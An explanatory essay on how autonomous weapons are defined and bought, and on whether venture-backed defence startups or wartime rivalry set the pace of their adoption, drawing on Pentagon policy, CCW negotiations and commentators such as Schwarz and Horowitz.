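# How Companies and the Defence Industry Affect the Pace of Autonomous Weapons, and Whether Fielded Systems Can Be Reversed

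## What counts as an autonomous weapon, who builds them and how they are bought

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Most of those now discussed are drones and loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that wait over an area and then dive onto a target with a built-in warhead. The idea predates the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Newer software can recognise a truck or a person in a camera image, and it runs on a processor cheap enough to lose with the drone.

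Two questions about autonomous weapons matter most for policy. The first is whether AI companies, defence startups and their investors bring these weapons into service sooner than armed forces would otherwise have had them, or whether war and rivalry between states mostly set the pace. The second is whether rules can still restrict or remove a weapon after armed forces have fielded it, meaning delivered it to units for operational use. The answers depend partly on which weapons count as autonomous, and governments have only recently begun to agree on that.

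### Why states disagree on the definition

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive allows autonomous weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. Most proposals for them must go through a demanding review by senior officials, but a person need not approve each strike, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from a Washington think tank. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum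 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a working description, which covers any set of weapons and other technology that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari judged the description a mixed success because it is detailed but does not address questions that will return in any negotiation.

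Governments argue over the wording because it decides which weapons a later rule would cover. A broad definition includes air-defence systems and missiles that many armed forces already own. A narrow one may cover few weapons now in service, if any. France, for example, has reserved the term for fully autonomous systems that can change their own rules of operation. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to narrow the description, because all the prohibitions and duties in the draft depend on it. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the wording is only descriptive and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

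A single verb can affect which weapons a definition covers. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded a dispute in 2025 over the word "identify". The draft then covered only weapons that "select" and "engage" targets, but the adopted text has all three verbs. A definition is harder to meet when the machine must perform more functions alone, so a weapon whose targets a person identifies beforehand might fall under the two-verb definition but not the three-verb one.

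A harder disagreement is over when software and other technology count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts counted technology only if it was "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. The group's Chair regards the two phrases as equivalent, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, a sensor may spot a target, a program may confirm it and another machine may fire. These roles can change during an operation, so nobody can say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the weapon. Read literally, the adopted text could cover a sensor merely because its data might reach an autonomous weapon.

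CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* deliberately recommends what Sari treats as a possible side effect, a definition that covers software as well as munitions. It argues that lethal decisions happen in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike, and that a definition confined to the drone or missile leaves that software outside the rules. A firm that sells a general-purpose AI model to a military headquarters does not make autonomous weapons if only munitions count, but under the wider definition it might, if the model selects targets and directs force without an operator.

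### Degrees of human involvement

Armed forces can choose among three main levels of human control over a weapon. At the most restrictive level, software may find and track a target and propose a strike, but an operator must approve each attack before the weapon fires. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop".

With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The operator's inaction counts as consent, so the value of this safeguard depends on how much time operators have and how many weapons they are watching. A crew defending a ship against a missile may have a few seconds. With a human "out of the loop", no person is involved after launch, and people decide beforehand where and when to send the weapon and what it may attack.

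The Pentagon's own categories match these only roughly, as Noah Tan explained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). The Pentagon calls weapons with a person on the loop "operator-supervised" and those with nobody in the loop "autonomous". Its third category, "semi-autonomous", is close to in-the-loop control but somewhat looser. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only what an operator has selected, but the operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, without approving the attack on each tank separately.

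### A worked example

Terminal guidance is the final step of an attack, in which software steers the weapon into a chosen target. For example, the operator of a small attack drone sees an enemy armoured vehicle on the drone's video feed and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone stores the vehicle's appearance and follows it from frame to frame. If a jammer cuts the radio link as the drone descends, the operator loses the video, but the software keeps steering so that the vehicle stays in the centre of the image, and the drone hits it a few seconds later. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a chosen target in this way after losing the link.

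By the Pentagon's definition, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even though nobody could have called off the attack at the end. But if the tracking fails, for example because smoke hides the vehicle and the software locks onto a similar one nearby, the drone attacks something that no person chose. An earlier version of the Pentagon's directive addressed this case by requiring designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon cut off from its operator does not choose a new target on its own.

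The same kind of drone can also search for its own target. The operator draws a box on a map, enters "armoured vehicles" as the type of target, sets a thirty-minute limit and launches the drone. It flies a search pattern while its software compares the camera's images with the examples it learned in training. When the match is close enough, the drone attacks. People chose the area, the type of target and the time limit, but no one chose that particular vehicle or knew it was there.

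The two flights differ in who selects the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), from the US military academy's centre for the law of war, treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition. Setting the parameters of a search does not by itself exclude a weapon, as the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft of the Geneva description, made explicit. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the Chair made the same distinction before adoption. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation, they have determined the targets, but if they name a class and the system determines which members of it to attack, the system still fits the description.

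Many cases fall between the two. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible if it destroys the wrong vehicles.

### One airframe, several degrees of autonomy

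Both drones in the example could be the same aircraft, since each needs a camera, a processor, motors and a warhead. They differ in whether the software can detect targets as well as follow them, and whether it must wait for an operator's approval before it attacks. An armed force can change either with an update, and an inspector looking at the aircraft on the ground would see no difference. Such a drone has optional autonomy, meaning that it can act alone and the user chooses whether to switch that ability on.

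Just Security describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence startup, as able to carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which is control "in the loop". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that many loitering munitions also reportedly needed an operator's approval to strike. It linked this to uncertainty about when and where the weapons would use force among civilians.

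When autonomy is optional, it is hard to establish whether a weapon operated autonomously in war. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Examining the airframe cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on the settings in use that day.

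Two honest counts of the world's autonomous weapons can differ widely because they use different definitions. The Geneva description depends on what a system can do, so an Altius that always waits for approval would probably still qualify. Tan reads the Pentagon's definition as depending on whether the weapon is both able and authorised to attack alone, which would make the same drone semi-autonomous. The capability is not new. Israel's Harpy, which finds enemy radars and destroys them without help, has arguably met the American technical definition since the early 1990s. Bareis and Bächle observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that many definitions leave room for very different technologies. A claim that such weapons are "already here" or "years away" is therefore worth little unless the speaker says which definition applies.

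### Who makes them

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply general-purpose models rather than airframes or warheads. Their models can summarise intelligence, write code and suggest courses of action to planners. The largest ones need a data centre to run, so they are used more often in a headquarters than aboard a small drone. These firms are still part of the debate over autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the use of Anthropic's Claude model in fully autonomous ones.

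Defence startups such as Anduril, Shield AI and the German firm Helsing sell drones, the software that flies and coordinates them, or both. Many develop a product with venture capital before looking for a military buyer. Anduril's Lattice software lets one operator command a team of drones. CSIS complains that every drone manufacturer ships a control system like this that works only with its own aircraft, which leaves armed forces with equipment that cannot work together.

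Prime contractors are the large, established arms companies, such as Lockheed Martin. They supply aircraft, ships and missiles, and maintain them for decades. They also have factories that already meet military standards and experience in joining thousands of parts from other firms into one system. The government normally pays for much of the development.

Wartime manufacturers are the firms and workshops that have emerged to supply a current war, mainly in Ukraine and Russia. They supply cheap drones in very large numbers and change the design quickly when soldiers report a problem. CSIS estimates that Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and consumes hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At that scale, adding a cheap guidance module to each drone can spread autonomy further than an advanced aircraft that an armed force buys by the dozen.

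### From requirement to fielding

In peacetime a weapon usually reaches soldiers in four stages, described here for the American system because it matters most for the companies above. First, the armed force sets a requirement, which states the range, payload and price it needs and how much control an operator must keep. Second, officials pay one or more companies to build a prototype that soldiers can try, often under special authority that frees officials from many ordinary purchasing rules. Third, if the results are good, the weapon may become a "programme of record", with its own manager and line in the defence budget. Fourth, the force buys the weapon in quantity, trains crews, stocks spare parts and fields it, normally only after it has become a programme of record.

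Two pieces of military software illustrate the middle stages. The US Army gave prototype contracts for its new command-and-control network, launched in July 2025, to Lockheed Martin and Anduril, each leading its own team of companies. The Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and helps staff find targets, is further along. The deputy defence secretary made it a formal programme of record in March 2026.

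Officials also turn general principles about human control into specifications during these stages. A notice from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, about a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes procurement as the phase in which officials conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If a contract does not require the operator's approval before each strike, the manufacturer has little reason to design for it.

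Many young companies fail between building a prototype and winning a procurement programme, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". A successful trial does not create a budget to buy the product. Prototype money usually comes from research funds, whereas production needs procurement money approved by Congress. The armed services draw up their budget requests about two years before they can spend the funds. The office that ran the trial is often not the one that would buy the weapon, so the company must find a new sponsor, which may have to cut something else to make room. When Congress passes its budget late, the stopgap law that funds the government in the meantime generally forbids new programmes. The company must also show that it can produce thousands of identical units, secure its software and support the product for years, and a handful of prototypes cannot prove this.

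War gets new systems to soldiers faster. Delta, the software Ukraine uses to coordinate its drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew one application at a time as units asked for more. CSIS contrasts this with the American habit of starting with a grand design and spending years rolling it out from the top down.

The Pentagon is trying to make it clearer who is responsible for autonomous systems. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), a Pentagon memorandum, created a single manager in June. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that the manager's remit covers both offensive and defensive unmanned systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous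 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the follow-up guidance of early December. A permanent command could provide the sponsor that many prototypes lack, though it would not by itself change the budget calendar. During a delay, a startup has to rely on its investors' money until the programme arrives, whereas a prime contractor has income from its other programmes.

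## The case that investors and companies set the pace

The investors who fund a startup through such a delay need it to grow quickly. Critics of the industry argue that this need now pushes armed forces into autonomous weapons sooner than their own planning would. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes the fullest version of this case in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025). "Blitzscaling" is a Silicon Valley term for growing at top speed and accepting waste and mistakes. Schwarz argues that technology companies and their financiers, rather than governments, now dictate the pace of military innovation.

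Military orders once helped to build Silicon Valley, and Lockheed's missile and space business was the region's largest employer until the 1990s. Venture capitalists then largely ignored defence for about two decades because a few prime contractors dominated the market, contracts took years to arrive, and many investors feared that profiting from weapons would harm their reputation. They began to return in the mid-2010s, when they needed new places to invest the money they had made in consumer technology and the Pentagon had started to court them. According to Schwarz, they found that the Pentagon bought too slowly for their business and set out to change that.

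### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, and uses it to buy shares in startups. The managers collect a yearly fee of 2 to 3% of the portfolio's value, plus 20 to 30% of any gains. The firm realises these gains only at the "exit", when a startup lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. Schwarz puts the usual time to exit at 10 to 12 years. Until then, the startup raises more money every 12 to 18 months, and investors expect it to be worth more each time.

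Most of these investments disappoint. According to figures Schwarz cites, about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, while the typical fund hopes to earn back three to five times what it invested.

Suppose a fund invests $2 million in each of 50 companies and aims to turn that $100 million into $300 million in ten years. If 6% of the deals bring in 60% of the $300 million, three companies must return $180 million, or $60 million each, which is 30 times the original stake. The other 47 companies return the remaining $120 million, or about $2.6 million each, which is a poor result for ten years.

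To return $60 million on a $2 million stake, a company has to become very large. If the $2 million bought a tenth of the company, the company was then worth $20 million. Later investors receive new shares, so the fund's share may shrink to a twentieth. For a twentieth to be worth $60 million, the company must be worth $1.2 billion. Investors call a private company worth more than $1 billion a "unicorn", and this fund needs three of them among its 50.

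The fund cannot know which three will succeed, so it wants all 50 to try. A company that doubles its value returns $4 million, and the fund would need 45 such companies to match its three winners. It would therefore regard a sound small business that sells a few dozen drones a year to one army as close to a failure.

Delay also lowers investors' annual return. Tripling the money in ten years amounts to about 11.6% a year, but if the same exit comes after twelve years the return falls to about 9.6%. The startup's problem is more urgent, because it may have only enough cash for 18 months. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped set up the Pentagon's innovation office in Silicon Valley, wrote that most of the Pentagon took 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract. In a passage that Schwarz quotes, they argued that no chief executive who needed revenue before the next funding round could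 wait that long. Even if the company loses money on every unit, a large early order can bring in revenue and persuade the next investors that growth will continue.

Defence startups also offer investors fewer profitable exits. According to a trade article that Schwarz cites, a buyer may pay a multiple of 10 or 15 for a software firm, but the normal multiple in defence is 1 or 2. A prime contractor's share price falls if it pays a higher multiple for a startup than investors pay for its own shares. A sale to Lockheed Martin therefore rarely earns enough for the fund that backed the startup, so the startup has to aim to become Lockheed Martin's rival.

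Autonomous weapons suit investors' financial calculations better than most military products do. A company can copy its software onto another thousand drones at almost no cost, and an army that uses up its drones must keep ordering more. Warships and fighter jets take much longer to produce and replace.

The ten-year deadline is less strict for the most successful companies. PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, found that older unicorns have put off going public partly because private money remains easy to raise. Anduril, founded in 2017, is still private and lets its employees sell shares to investors instead. But companies that postpone the exit still face pressure to grow. In July 2026 Anduril discussed a two-stage funding round in which the higher price at the second stage might depend on the company meeting financial targets, according to two people familiar with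 the talks cited in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026).

### Investment and valuations in 2025 and 2026

Investors put record sums into defence technology in 2025, but the companies that track these deals disagree widely on the amount. Two of the figures below come from Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026), and the third comes from The Washington Times (2026).

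| Tracker | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | Venture deals, including firms with mainly civilian markets | $27.2bn | $49.1bn | – |
| CB Insights | Share purchases, including dual-use firms under its own classification | $7.3bn | $17.9bn | – |
| Crunchbase | Firms serving the military, national security and law enforcement | – | $9.6bn | $14.6bn by mid-June |

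The highest count for 2025 is five times the lowest, mainly because many AI and electronics firms sell to both civilian and military customers. PitchBook's record figure for defence exits in 2025, for example, includes Nvidia's purchase of Groq, a maker of AI chips. None of the three counts isolates autonomous weapons, and their only shared finding is that investment is rising fast. This investment is still a small part of venture funding. US companies of every kind raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Axios (2026), and the Crunchbase figure is roughly 3 or 4% of that.

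Anduril's valuation has risen faster than the market as a whole. Investors valued the company at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion in May 2026. In October, an offer to buy employees' shares valued it at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). For comparison, Lockheed Martin was worth $130 billion in July. The October valuation is about 41 times Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion, a price that makes sense only if sales multiply. In October, Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, described the company's task as a "massive, unprecedented ramp in defense production".

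### Five channels of influence

Rheinmetall followed the usual order of procurement with its Lynx XM30 infantry vehicle, which it developed with the US Army to meet the Army's stated needs, according to Elise Lefeuvre (2025), in *Military Innovation*. Helsing began with the product instead. It first wrote software for air combat and software to identify and locate targets, assign weapons to them and engage them, and only later moved on to strike drones with its own software built in. Milrem Robotics, an Estonian firm, likewise wrote software for autonomous operations before it built combat vehicles. Once such a product exists, an officer drafting a requirement can draw on a working example that already includes autonomy. However, the order of development does not prove that the company created the demand. Aeralis, a British startup that also began with software, developed its aircraft in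 partnership with the Royal Air Force.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that backs both Anduril and Shield AI, spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, according to Schwarz. The largest technology companies spend far more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent the most of them in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, described a spike among AI companies in the same quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. Very little of this money can be tied to weapons, because companies in the United States must disclose which subjects they lobbied on but report only one total for all of them. The AI companies also had reason to lobby on antitrust and AI regulation.

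More than 50 former Pentagon officials worked for venture firms by the time Schwarz wrote. Shah, for example, ran the Pentagon's innovation office and then became managing partner of Shield Capital, which invests in defence startups. Former officials know which office controls a budget and whom to call there. Some also press the Pentagon to spend more on new technology in general, which helps every company in their firm's portfolio. Prime contractors have hired retired officers for the same purpose for decades, but venture firms want more of the spending to go to new technology.

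People also move from industry into advisory posts. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016 and later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, while he held investments in military technology. Ownership can create a similar conflict of interest without anyone changing jobs. The venture firm 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, bought a stake in Anduril in June 2025. Since then Anduril has won 135 government contracts and received about $1.8 billion from them, according to ABC News reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Another Pentagon Contract Benefits Trump's Family* (2026). Those figures came out as President Trump announced a further $6.6 billion investment with the company. Asked about Anduril's ties to the administration, its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, replied, "We win based on the merits." The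 contracts alone cannot show whether he is right, because either better products or better connections could help a company win them.

In June 2023 thirteen companies and investment firms, among them Anduril, Palantir and Founders Fund, wrote an open letter to Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Founders Fund is a venture firm with stakes in both Palantir and Anduril. The signatories asked Austin to modernise the Pentagon, align capital markets more closely with its aims, give technology companies stronger reasons to sell to it, and create a fund to support proven technologies until they won a full contract.

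Some companies went to court instead. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over rocket launches awarded without competition, and dropped the case when the Air Force opened the launches to other bidders. Palantir sued the Army in 2016 because the terms for a new intelligence system shut it out. It won, and later secured a contract for the system, a deal Schwarz values at $823 million. When Palantir listed on the stock exchange in 2020, it told investors that the victory was changing procurement across the federal government and had enlarged the company's market.

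The Pentagon did change its rules. In 2020 it adopted a new framework with a separate, quicker route for buying software. It also made much more use of its special authority for prototype contracts, which has benefited both Anduril and Palantir. Later it opened an Office of Strategic Capital to connect startups with private investors. Schwarz objects that the quicker routes come with less oversight. However, the 2020 framework came three years before the open letter, and officials who were tired of slow programmes had their own reasons to want it, which complicates her account.

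**Promoting a picture of future war.** Schwarz discusses this last channel at greatest length. She writes that startups and their investors keep saying that bureaucracy is the military's main problem, that the prime contractors' tanks and jets are unfit for the next war, and that a conflict with China may be close. In its 2021 report, the commission that Schmidt chaired mentioned China 604 times and urged the government to buy AI faster. Anduril has an internal slogan, "China 27", meaning that it disregards any weapon that would not be ready for a war with China by 2027. A company can profit from such claims whether or not it is right about China, because its valuation rises when investors and officials find the war plausible. Schwarz points out that the investors may have sold their shares before anyone learns whether the war happens.

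This channel became more formal in the autumn of 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons and the future of warfare, and gave roles in it to Elon Musk and to Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder. McQue and Bowman (2026) noted in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril could both gain from the study's recommendations. This is the clearest case here of suppliers helping to define what their customer will need.

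Schwarz treats the Pentagon's Replicator programme as an example of all of this. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would acquire thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. Startups make such drones, the timetable was close to the interval between two funding rounds, and the Pentagon could place repeat orders because the drones were expendable. Hicks also used the industry's language, telling a 2024 conference hosted by Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", with the exception of the law and the Constitution.

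### Secrecy and the cost of speed

Yasmin Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, is more concerned with what happens to weapons that companies develop quickly and out of public view. She accepts that defence firms need some secrecy and that they move faster than governments. But she thinks the slow steps in procurement are also how a democracy controls its armed forces. Legislators examine spending, officials check that a product complies with the law, and someone has to answer for the result. A reform that cuts one of these steps to save time also removes a chance to find a fault. Afina writes that companies making weapons "practically lose the right to say 'Oops'", whereas in many other industries they can release a flawed product and correct it later.

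She also argues that, unless a contract forbids it, a firm that sells military AI to one government may later sell it to a hostile one or to an armed group. (Many countries restrict such sales through export controls, so the danger is greater for software that nobody has classified as military.) She proposes stronger parliamentary oversight of defence spending, tougher procurement terms and binding rules on the companies.

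Roberto González, in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, links the risk of faulty weapons to pressure from investors. He notes that the Pentagon still spends most of its budget on conventional weapons, but that a growing share goes to startups with a "move fast and break things" culture. Because their investors want quick returns, these startups are under pressure to design, build and sell weapons before testing them properly. González expects the resulting weapons to be expensive and unpredictable, and to endanger both soldiers and civilians.

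In its strongest form, the argument is that investors and companies affect both how quickly weapons are fielded and how good they are. The fund model makes a company need large orders early. The company and its investors use the five channels to obtain them, and the reforms they ask for weaken the checks that would have slowed down a bad product. This doesn't require bad faith, since an investor may sincerely believe that autonomous drones will deter China and also need them to sell soon.

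### Influence on priorities and effect on speed

Schwarz relies on speeches, company statements, official documents and individual cases. These are good evidence that investors tried to influence the Pentagon, and fair evidence that they changed what it talks about and how it buys. This evidence does not show how much sooner any weapon reached a military unit. To measure that, someone could compare the time from first requirement to fielding for similar weapons from companies with and without venture backing, or at the same office before and after a reform. Schwarz does neither, and her article is more about military norms and practices than delivery dates.

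The similarity between the Pentagon's language and Silicon Valley's is also weaker evidence of investors' influence than it seems. Officials may repeat a slogan because investors persuaded them, because they already agreed, or because they were speaking at an investors' conference. Influence ran in both directions from the start. Ash Carter, as defence secretary, opened the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office in 2015 and made Schmidt an adviser.

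War may explain much of the investment too. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights told Defense News that Ukraine had shown drones and autonomous systems working in real combat, "fundamentally shifting how VCs view defense investments". Reuters likewise linked enthusiasm for Anduril in July 2026 to the American conflict with Iran. If investors arrive because a war has created demand, their money may still speed up development, but it is not the original cause. Autonomous weapons also existed long before these investors took an interest. Israel's Harpy dates from a time when venture capital was avoiding defence.

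Parts of the argument suggest that pressure from investors can also slow fielding. Schwarz writes that the need to raise money encourages startups to promise more than they can deliver, and she cites a report that Anduril's software updates were slow to arrive. Such hype raises spending on autonomy more reliably than it raises the number of working weapons, and a company that oversells an immature product can slow fielding by drawing money and attention away from one that works.

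By CB Insights' count, American defence startups raised $14.2 billion in 2025, just under a tenth of the $148 billion that the Pentagon requested for research, development and testing in its 2025 budget. Schwarz, in *Unicorns for Uniforms*, concedes that venture capital is small beside the whole defence market but argues that its influence is out of proportion to its size. That is plausible, since a small sum spent on prototypes and lobbying can affect how officials spend a much larger one. But such an indirect effect is harder to test, because it would appear in government budgets, where it is difficult to separate from other reasons for buying drones.

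### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the startups answer that a company cannot field a weapon. Only states buy military equipment, as Lefeuvre stresses, and soldiers decide whether a product is good enough to use. She values the startups because they build prototypes faster and take more risks than the established firms. But they have small teams and limited money, so they depend on those firms for engineering knowledge, test sites and factories. Helsing works with Airbus, and Saab has bought a stake in it. On this view, the startups speed up one stage of a process that governments and prime contractors still control. Lefeuvre also thinks it unfair to call the older industry backward, since demanding military customers have made it invest heavily in research. Her point weakens the startups' sales pitch. It also weakens Schwarz's case, because it suggests that armed forces were already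 asking for advanced technology and getting it.

The second answer is that slow procurement was a real fault, and investors were right to complain about it. Making a promising drone wait two years for a budget line does not necessarily make it safer or more lawful. Schwarz accepts that defence might benefit from more agile processes, that some autonomy may give an advantage in combat, and that the companies' claims are not all false. But she doubts that buying startups' products faster and in larger numbers is the way to achieve this. The two sides disagree about which delays are useful. Delays for legal review and realistic testing clearly are, while waiting for Congress to pass a late budget is not, and much of the argument about "bureaucracy" does not distinguish between them.

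Many investors dropped their earlier objections to defence after 2022. They deny that they lowered their moral standards for profit, and Saltzman reports that they now describe such investments as support for democratic values. Schwarz suspects that the objections were never strong and that investors dropped them once the possible gains grew, though either motive would send money to the same companies.

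The defenders' last argument is that other countries are building these weapons without Silicon Valley's encouragement. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* attributes their spread mainly to their military value in a more violent world, and mentions venture capital only in passing. China directs civilian technology firms towards military goals as state policy. Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used drones that can kill without oversight, because each needs an advantage in a war of attrition. If rivals would field autonomous weapons anyway, American investors could affect who supplies them and perhaps how soon, but refusing to invest would not keep them off the battlefield.

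## The case that war and rival states set the pace, and that slowing down is dangerous

A state that delays autonomous weapons while its rivals build them may have to fight those rivals with none of its own. Founders of defence companies, American officials and some scholars of military technology therefore see delay as the greater danger. They argue that armed forces want autonomy because of what happens in battle and what their enemies are doing, and that companies respond to that demand.

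In his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey (2025), imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision weapons in eight days and the island falls within weeks. In his second version, a fleet of autonomous drones is already stationed in the region, alongside unmanned submarines, warships and aircraft, and the invasion fails. Karp and Zamiska, both of Palantir, argue in their 2025 book *The Technological Republic* that software will deter war in this century as nuclear weapons did in the last. They complain that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, 0.2% of its proposed budget, and they call for a new Manhattan Project. Palantir's 22-point summary of the book, posted in April 2026, drew 32 million views, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

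Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has used similar language, calling for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed" and telling the leaders of Project Meridian to identify "capabilities we must master" (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, makes a more careful case. He thinks autonomous weapons are increasingly necessary, but also says which ones would be hard to use well.

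### Jamming and the lost radio link

The most practical argument is that an army facing heavy jamming needs drones with onboard software that can finish an attack. An enemy can jam a remotely piloted drone by transmitting on the frequencies that carry its video and commands, and the jamming is usually worst near the target. A jammed drone without that software will probably miss.

Throughout the war, Russian jamming has often made Ukraine's cheap civilian drones useless, and Ukraine began to look for autonomous systems that are harder to stop, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Luckey argues that an army that insists on remote control shows the enemy exactly what to attack. In a 2026 interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that autonomy over the last kilometre had become an "absolute necessity" for armies facing such jamming. Some Ukrainian units instead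 steer their drones through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, but Horowitz pointed out that the cables can be cut.

This is a good argument for terminal guidance, but a much weaker one for letting a machine choose the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the operator marked a tank before the link failed, the software only has to keep following that tank. Hitting a bridge or a fuel depot is even simpler, because a person can enter the coordinates before launch and the drone only has to navigate to them.

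Jamming is a stronger argument for letting software select targets when the target moves and the jamming covers most of the route. A drone that loses its link 20 kilometres out needs another 12 minutes to arrive, by which time a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be 6 kilometres away. The operator can't see the truck without the link, so either the software searches for it or the army uses another weapon. Horowitz expects this problem in the Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications. Jamming can therefore justify machine selection against mobile targets beyond a dependable link, but most of the drone attacks that people cite in its favour happen at much shorter range.

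Ukrainian manufacturers have often solved the easier problem of recognising or following a target, without having to tell which side it belongs to. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a study for RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes software from the Ukrainian company Saker that recognises Russian armoured vehicles, including, its programmers say, camouflaged ones. Both armies use many of the same tanks, but the software does not have to tell whose tank it has found because an operator directs the drone's flight. Without the operator, it would have to make that distinction itself. The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* recounts a test of target following, in which another Ukrainian startup showed a visiting reporter a drone chasing the company's chief executive on a motorcycle down a dirt road.

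O'Neill and colleagues suggest that people could select targets in real time and then release weapons to attack them, which would free the force to fight elsewhere at the same time. They say this would keep much of the military benefit and avoid some of the unpredictability of letting machines select targets. They add that such a weapon would not be truly autonomous by most definitions.

### Cheap weapons in large numbers

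For decades accurate weapons were expensive, so the United States bought a small number of very good ones. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that the US advantage in accuracy is disappearing because commercial satellites, better manufacturing and AI have made accurate weapons cheap enough for Iran and the Houthis in Yemen. They call the result "precise mass". A military with too few ships, aircraft or soldiers can now make up part of the difference with thousands of cheap, accurate drones.

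Suppose an attacker launches 100 $30,000 drones, and the defender fires a $1 million missile at each one. The attacker spends $3 million and the defender spends $100 million. If ten drones get through, each hit costs the attacker $300,000, far less than the $2 million that some American air-launched missiles cost. A defender who relies only on expensive weapons will run short of money or missiles first. Horowitz and Schwartz still want the United States to keep its submarines and stealth aircraft, because an enemy has to find them before it can overwhelm them.

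Luckey applies the same reasoning to China, which by his figures has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity. In *I Saw the Future of War*, a speech to Taiwanese students in August 2025, Luckey (2025) said the lesson of Ukraine was that success depends on applying new technologies "in the largest numbers". He added that wars on this scale do not allow for one operator per machine.

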